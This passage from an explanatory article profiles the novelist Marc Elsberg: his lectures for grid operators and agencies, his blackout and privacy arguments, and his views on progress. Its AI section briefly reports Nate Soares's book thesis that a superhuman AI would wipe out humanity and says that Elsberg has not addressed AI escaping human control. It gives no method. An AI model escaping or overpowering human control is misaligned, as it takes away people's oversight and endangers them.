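| Austrian Power Grid | Operator of Austria's high-voltage grid | Lecture and panel discussion |
| RWE | German power producer | Reading and panel discussion |
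| Austrian Armed Forces | Military | Reading and presentation at a cyber security week |
| KfW | German state development bank | Lecture on power failures |
| Oracle | American database company | Lecture on data protection and big data |
| City of Vienna | Municipal government | Talk with the mayor, officials and data security experts |

These hosts have their own reasons to invite him. A disaster agency wants households to keep supplies, and a grid operator can use the story to argue for spending on the network. An alarming story is also good for the business of companies that sell protection against hackers, such as the distributor Infinigate, which booked him as a keynote speaker at a trade show.

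Organisers' biographies are weaker evidence. The property industry conference re.comm calls him a "thought leader" and says his intensive research makes him an expert on whatever he writes about. The European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in a Tyrolean village, calls him a "Pioneering Thinker" but misquotes the subtitle of "Zero" as "They know what is to be done" instead of "They know what you do". The European Commission says he has made his mark as a discussion partner for politicians and business. Alpbach and the Commission give neither a date nor a subject for his appearance. The latest book both mention is "Greed", so they probably wrote their texts between 2019 and 2021. Penguin adds that he has spoken about the horrors of a grid failure at a TEDx event, a local conference licensed by the American organisation TED, but doesn't say where or when.

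Organisers usually take such texts from the speaker or his publisher, so the praise is not an independent judgement.

In autumn 2014, Elsberg spoke in Berlin at the Forum Privatheit, a German research network on privacy, with the federal research minister Johanna Wanka in the audience. A year later he spoke at a data protection congress at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. He also took part in the 2019 European Literature Days, an Austrian festival.

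"Eden" came out on 25 February 2026, according to Penguin's sample chapter. Elsberg's engagements for it look more like an ordinary book tour. lit.COLOGNE, a large literature festival in Cologne, put him on its 2026 programme with the journalist Margarete von Schwarzkopf as host. Rausgegangen's *11. Krimifestival Erfurt*, an event listing, announces another reading from the novel.

### Teaching storytelling

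Elsberg began teaching storytelling at the University of Applied Arts Vienna in 2021, but it is unclear whether he still does. The filmmaker Clara Stern taught *Storytelling 1* there in the winter term of 2024, and Cordula Werner taught *Storytelling 2* a year later. Elsberg may have stopped, or he may teach only in some terms, as visiting lecturers at art schools often do.

The two courses whose teachers are known deal mainly with film. Stern covers perspective, dramaturgy, dialogue and editing, while Werner begins her course description by calling moviemaking "a manipulative game". Elsberg, a former creative director, would fit in with these teachers.

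### Power failures and emergency supplies

Elsberg's basic claim is that everything else depends on electricity. He told Steinke, in 2019 or later, that cutting off the grid is the fastest and most effective way to paralyse a society. He added that the cause could be natural or an attack, such as the hacking in his novel.

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, many Austrians feared that gas deliveries would stop. Elsberg explained in a newspaper article, much as the energy specialist Berit Erlach does, that an energy shortage differs from a blackout. The authorities can plan for a shortage and keep some control even if they have to disconnect some customers temporarily. He considered a blackout more dramatic than any planned cut because the authorities lose that control.

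Like Erlach, he did not count regional failures as blackouts, because the surrounding areas can usually send help quickly. This definition is stricter than everyday usage. It excludes the Berlin outage of January 2026 but includes the shorter, far larger collapse in Spain and Portugal.

Elsberg refers households to the recommendations of civil protection associations and ministries. He says these are easy to find online and that the pandemic showed they are useful in other crises too. In an interview with Deutsche Telekom, which he gave after "Zero" and before "Helix", he said he had kept two weeks' worth of food at home since his research for "Blackout". Steinke later reports that he has matches, a torch, a crank radio, and enough food and water for about ten days, which is less than the 14 days Steinke gives as the official minimum.

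Elsberg sees no conflict between stocking up and optimism. He told Deutsche Telekom that reserves of food, money, friends or physical fitness let people live more relaxed lives, and that earlier generations kept just as much in their pantries.

### Privacy as a form of power

Elsberg's most detailed argument is about data. His 2016 text *Macht und Wert* ("Power and Value") combines and updates his Berlin and Zurich talks. He begins by arguing that privacy has less to do with secrets than with power, in answer to the familiar objection to data protection that honest people have nothing to hide.

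Elsberg defines power as the ability to pursue one's own interests. He says people need somewhere to work out those interests without pressure to conform, and anyone who feels constantly watched begins to conform. He says privacy historically belonged to the elite, who slept in their own rooms while everyone else shared. It became a human right as ordinary citizens gained political power, and he thinks they could lose both together.

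He then ranks ways of exercising power. Force is the crudest. Democracies mostly use rules, which citizens help to make. The highest is to steer what people feel and want without their noticing, so that they think the idea is their own. He thinks internet companies have reached this level, and cites Facebook's secret experiment with its users' moods as an example. For that reason he considers companies more threatening than the state.

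Elsberg argues that when users agree to all this, the agreement is lopsided. Hardly anyone reads the terms, nobody tells users what their data are worth, and a person who refuses often has no comparable service to turn to. Courts sometimes declare contracts void when one side is so much weaker. Staying away does not help much either. When most people are as transparent as water, the few who are not stand out like bubbles, which he calls the mineral water effect.

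Elsberg recommends some precautions to Deutsche Telekom's readers, such as browsing anonymously, using fewer loyalty cards and sometimes leaving the phone at home. But he describes these as symbolic steps that send a signal to companies and authorities. Real protection, he says, takes a lot of effort and specialist knowledge, for him as well.

On 11 March 2014 the newspaper Die Welt published Thomas Jüngling's interview with Elsberg under the headline "Auch die Programmierer verlieren die Kontrolle" ("Even the programmers lose control"). Elsberg was probably referring to software that learns from data. In a conventional program, a person writes each rule, such as refusing a loan to anyone with unpaid debts. In a learning system, the programmer writes only the procedure for finding patterns, and the system derives its own rules from thousands of past loans. Those rules may be so complicated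 that even the system's developers can't say why it refused a particular customer.

In *Macht und Wert* he puts more blame on secrecy. He objects to a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that let Schufa, the country's main credit bureau, keep its scoring formula as a trade secret. The law has since moved closer to his position. In February 2025 the European Court of Justice ruled in an Austrian case that people affected by an automated credit check have a right to an explanation of how it used their data. A company can still ask a court or regulator to protect its trade secrets, but trade secrecy no longer automatically rules out an explanation. Such a ruling can reduce secrecy, but it can't make a system understandable if its own developers don't understand it.

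Elsberg overstates some of his claims in the lecture. He writes that experiments show Google and Facebook can already decide elections, though he wonders in brackets whether they only could. In the best-known experiment of this kind, Facebook showed some 60 million Americans a reminder to vote in 2010. Researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes, but nobody showed that this changed a result. He also describes China's social credit system as a rating of the whole population. In practice it became a collection of blacklists and local trials, aimed largely at companies and at people who ignore court orders, with no single national score for every citizen.

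He even asks whether data collection should count as hunting people and data trading as human trafficking. This is hard to take literally, since a person whose shopping habits have been sold is still free. Near the end he makes a better comparison, asking whether selling data that belong to me is like selling my labour, which I may do, or like selling my vote, which I may not. Elsberg clearly prefers the second view, because he thinks democracy depends on privacy as it depends on free elections. However, he does not explain where he would draw the line, and a ban on selling any personal data would rule out many harmless services.

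### Progress, jobs and the climate

Elsberg denies being against technology. "I am a big fan of progress", he told Deutsche Telekom, and he worried that hostility to technology was growing in Europe, particularly in German-speaking countries. When the interviewer attributed the slogan "Is progress a step backwards?" to him, he replied that his publisher had thought of it, and that it was an open question. In *Macht und Wert* he lists better mobility, health, safety and participation in society among the benefits of digital technology, says it saves lives, and concludes that refusing it makes no sense. He wants a balance of power between the people who use it and the companies that run it.

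In its introduction, Deutsche Telekom promised his views on basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work, but he never used the term. He said automation had begun to affect highly qualified people too, and nobody yet knew whether jobs would disappear or move to other industries, as they had in earlier technological revolutions. If they disappeared, he said, society would have to give up the principle that those who don't work don't eat. A basic income would be one way to do that, but he didn't propose it or say how much the state should pay or who should finance it. The published text still includes his note to the editor, "If too long, drop this passage", so he evidently answered in writing and thought the passage could be cut.

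His view of environmental thrillers has changed more. In the same interview he said that writers had used environmental protection and terrorism for decades, and that he had no interest in telling the same story again. He has since published "°C – Celsius" and "Eden". A statement he gave for the Vienna Ball of Sciences during the pandemic helps to explain the change. He said the climate crisis already had plenty of attention, so an author's task was to work out how to change the decisions of people, especially politicians. He had set himself an easier task in December 2014, when he told Deutsche Welle that a book has value if it opens up a new perspective on the world, "however small it might be".

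### Artificial intelligence

On 14 February 2026, eleven days before "Eden" came out, Elsberg was due to appear in Munich with Nate Soares, an American AI researcher. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that an AI far more capable than humans would wipe out humanity. Literaturhaus München announced the discussion in *Security in an Apocalyptic World*, with Anna Sauerbrey of the weekly Die Zeit as moderator. The discussion was part of a literary series that the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, calls an integral part of its programme.

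The invitation shows that the organisers thought Elsberg had something to say about catastrophes, but not that he shares Soares's view of AI. It would be equally wrong to infer his view from the helpful AI program in "Eden".

His earlier comments on the dangers of technology are about programs that score people, advice apps that may serve the company behind them, and automation. Neither *Macht und Wert* nor the Telekom interview discusses whether an advanced AI might escape human control, or proposes rules for the companies that develop it. His position on AI safety is therefore unclear. Several years before ChatGPT was released, Deutsche Telekom asked him how progressive he was as a writer, and he said he still did the writing himself because "there is no software that can do the job well enough".

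### How much authority does a novelist have?

Other specialists besides the civil protection experts Geier and Lauwe have supported Elsberg's research on the grid. Linus Neumann of the Chaos Computer Club, Germany's best-known association of hackers, told Steinke that smart meters are difficult to protect against attack, which supports the novel's central plot device. Armin Schuster, then head of the German civil protection office, and the science journalist Ranga Yogeshwar contributed to the premium edition of the book. Contributors are unlikely to attack the book they write for, but Schuster, as a senior official, would probably have declined if he had thought it irresponsible.

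Elsberg has no training in electrical engineering, computer science or law, and he moves to a new field with almost every book. Research for a novel can teach an intelligent outsider how a system might fail, but it is less useful for judging how often that will happen, and a thriller writer has good reason to pick the worst case. Most engineers would agree with Elsberg that a blackout "can happen", but they would want to add how unlikely it is. The April 2022 article sensibly had Elsberg explain what a loss of control would mean and the engineer Robert Schürhuber estimate the odds. Similarly, the University of Bremen used the novel as the starting point for an interview and put the technical questions to its own experts.

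Even professional readers can draw too broad a conclusion from the novel. In 2017, as storms devastated parts of the United States and South Asia, a reviewer for the American trade journal Power Magazine wrote that "Blackout" shows that a man-made attack on the power supply has far greater consequences than the weather. That may be true of bombs and missiles, as the attacks on Ukraine have since shown, but no cyberattack has yet caused an outage as long as those caused by the worst winter storms.

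Elsberg's lack of technical training matters less when he talks about privacy. Lawyers and engineers can explain what companies do with data, and he thanks the law professor Nikolaus Forgó for discussing the lecture with him. But whether people should be free to sell their privacy is a political question, and a novelist has as much right to an opinion on it as anyone else. His claim about elections, however, depends on evidence he doesn't supply.
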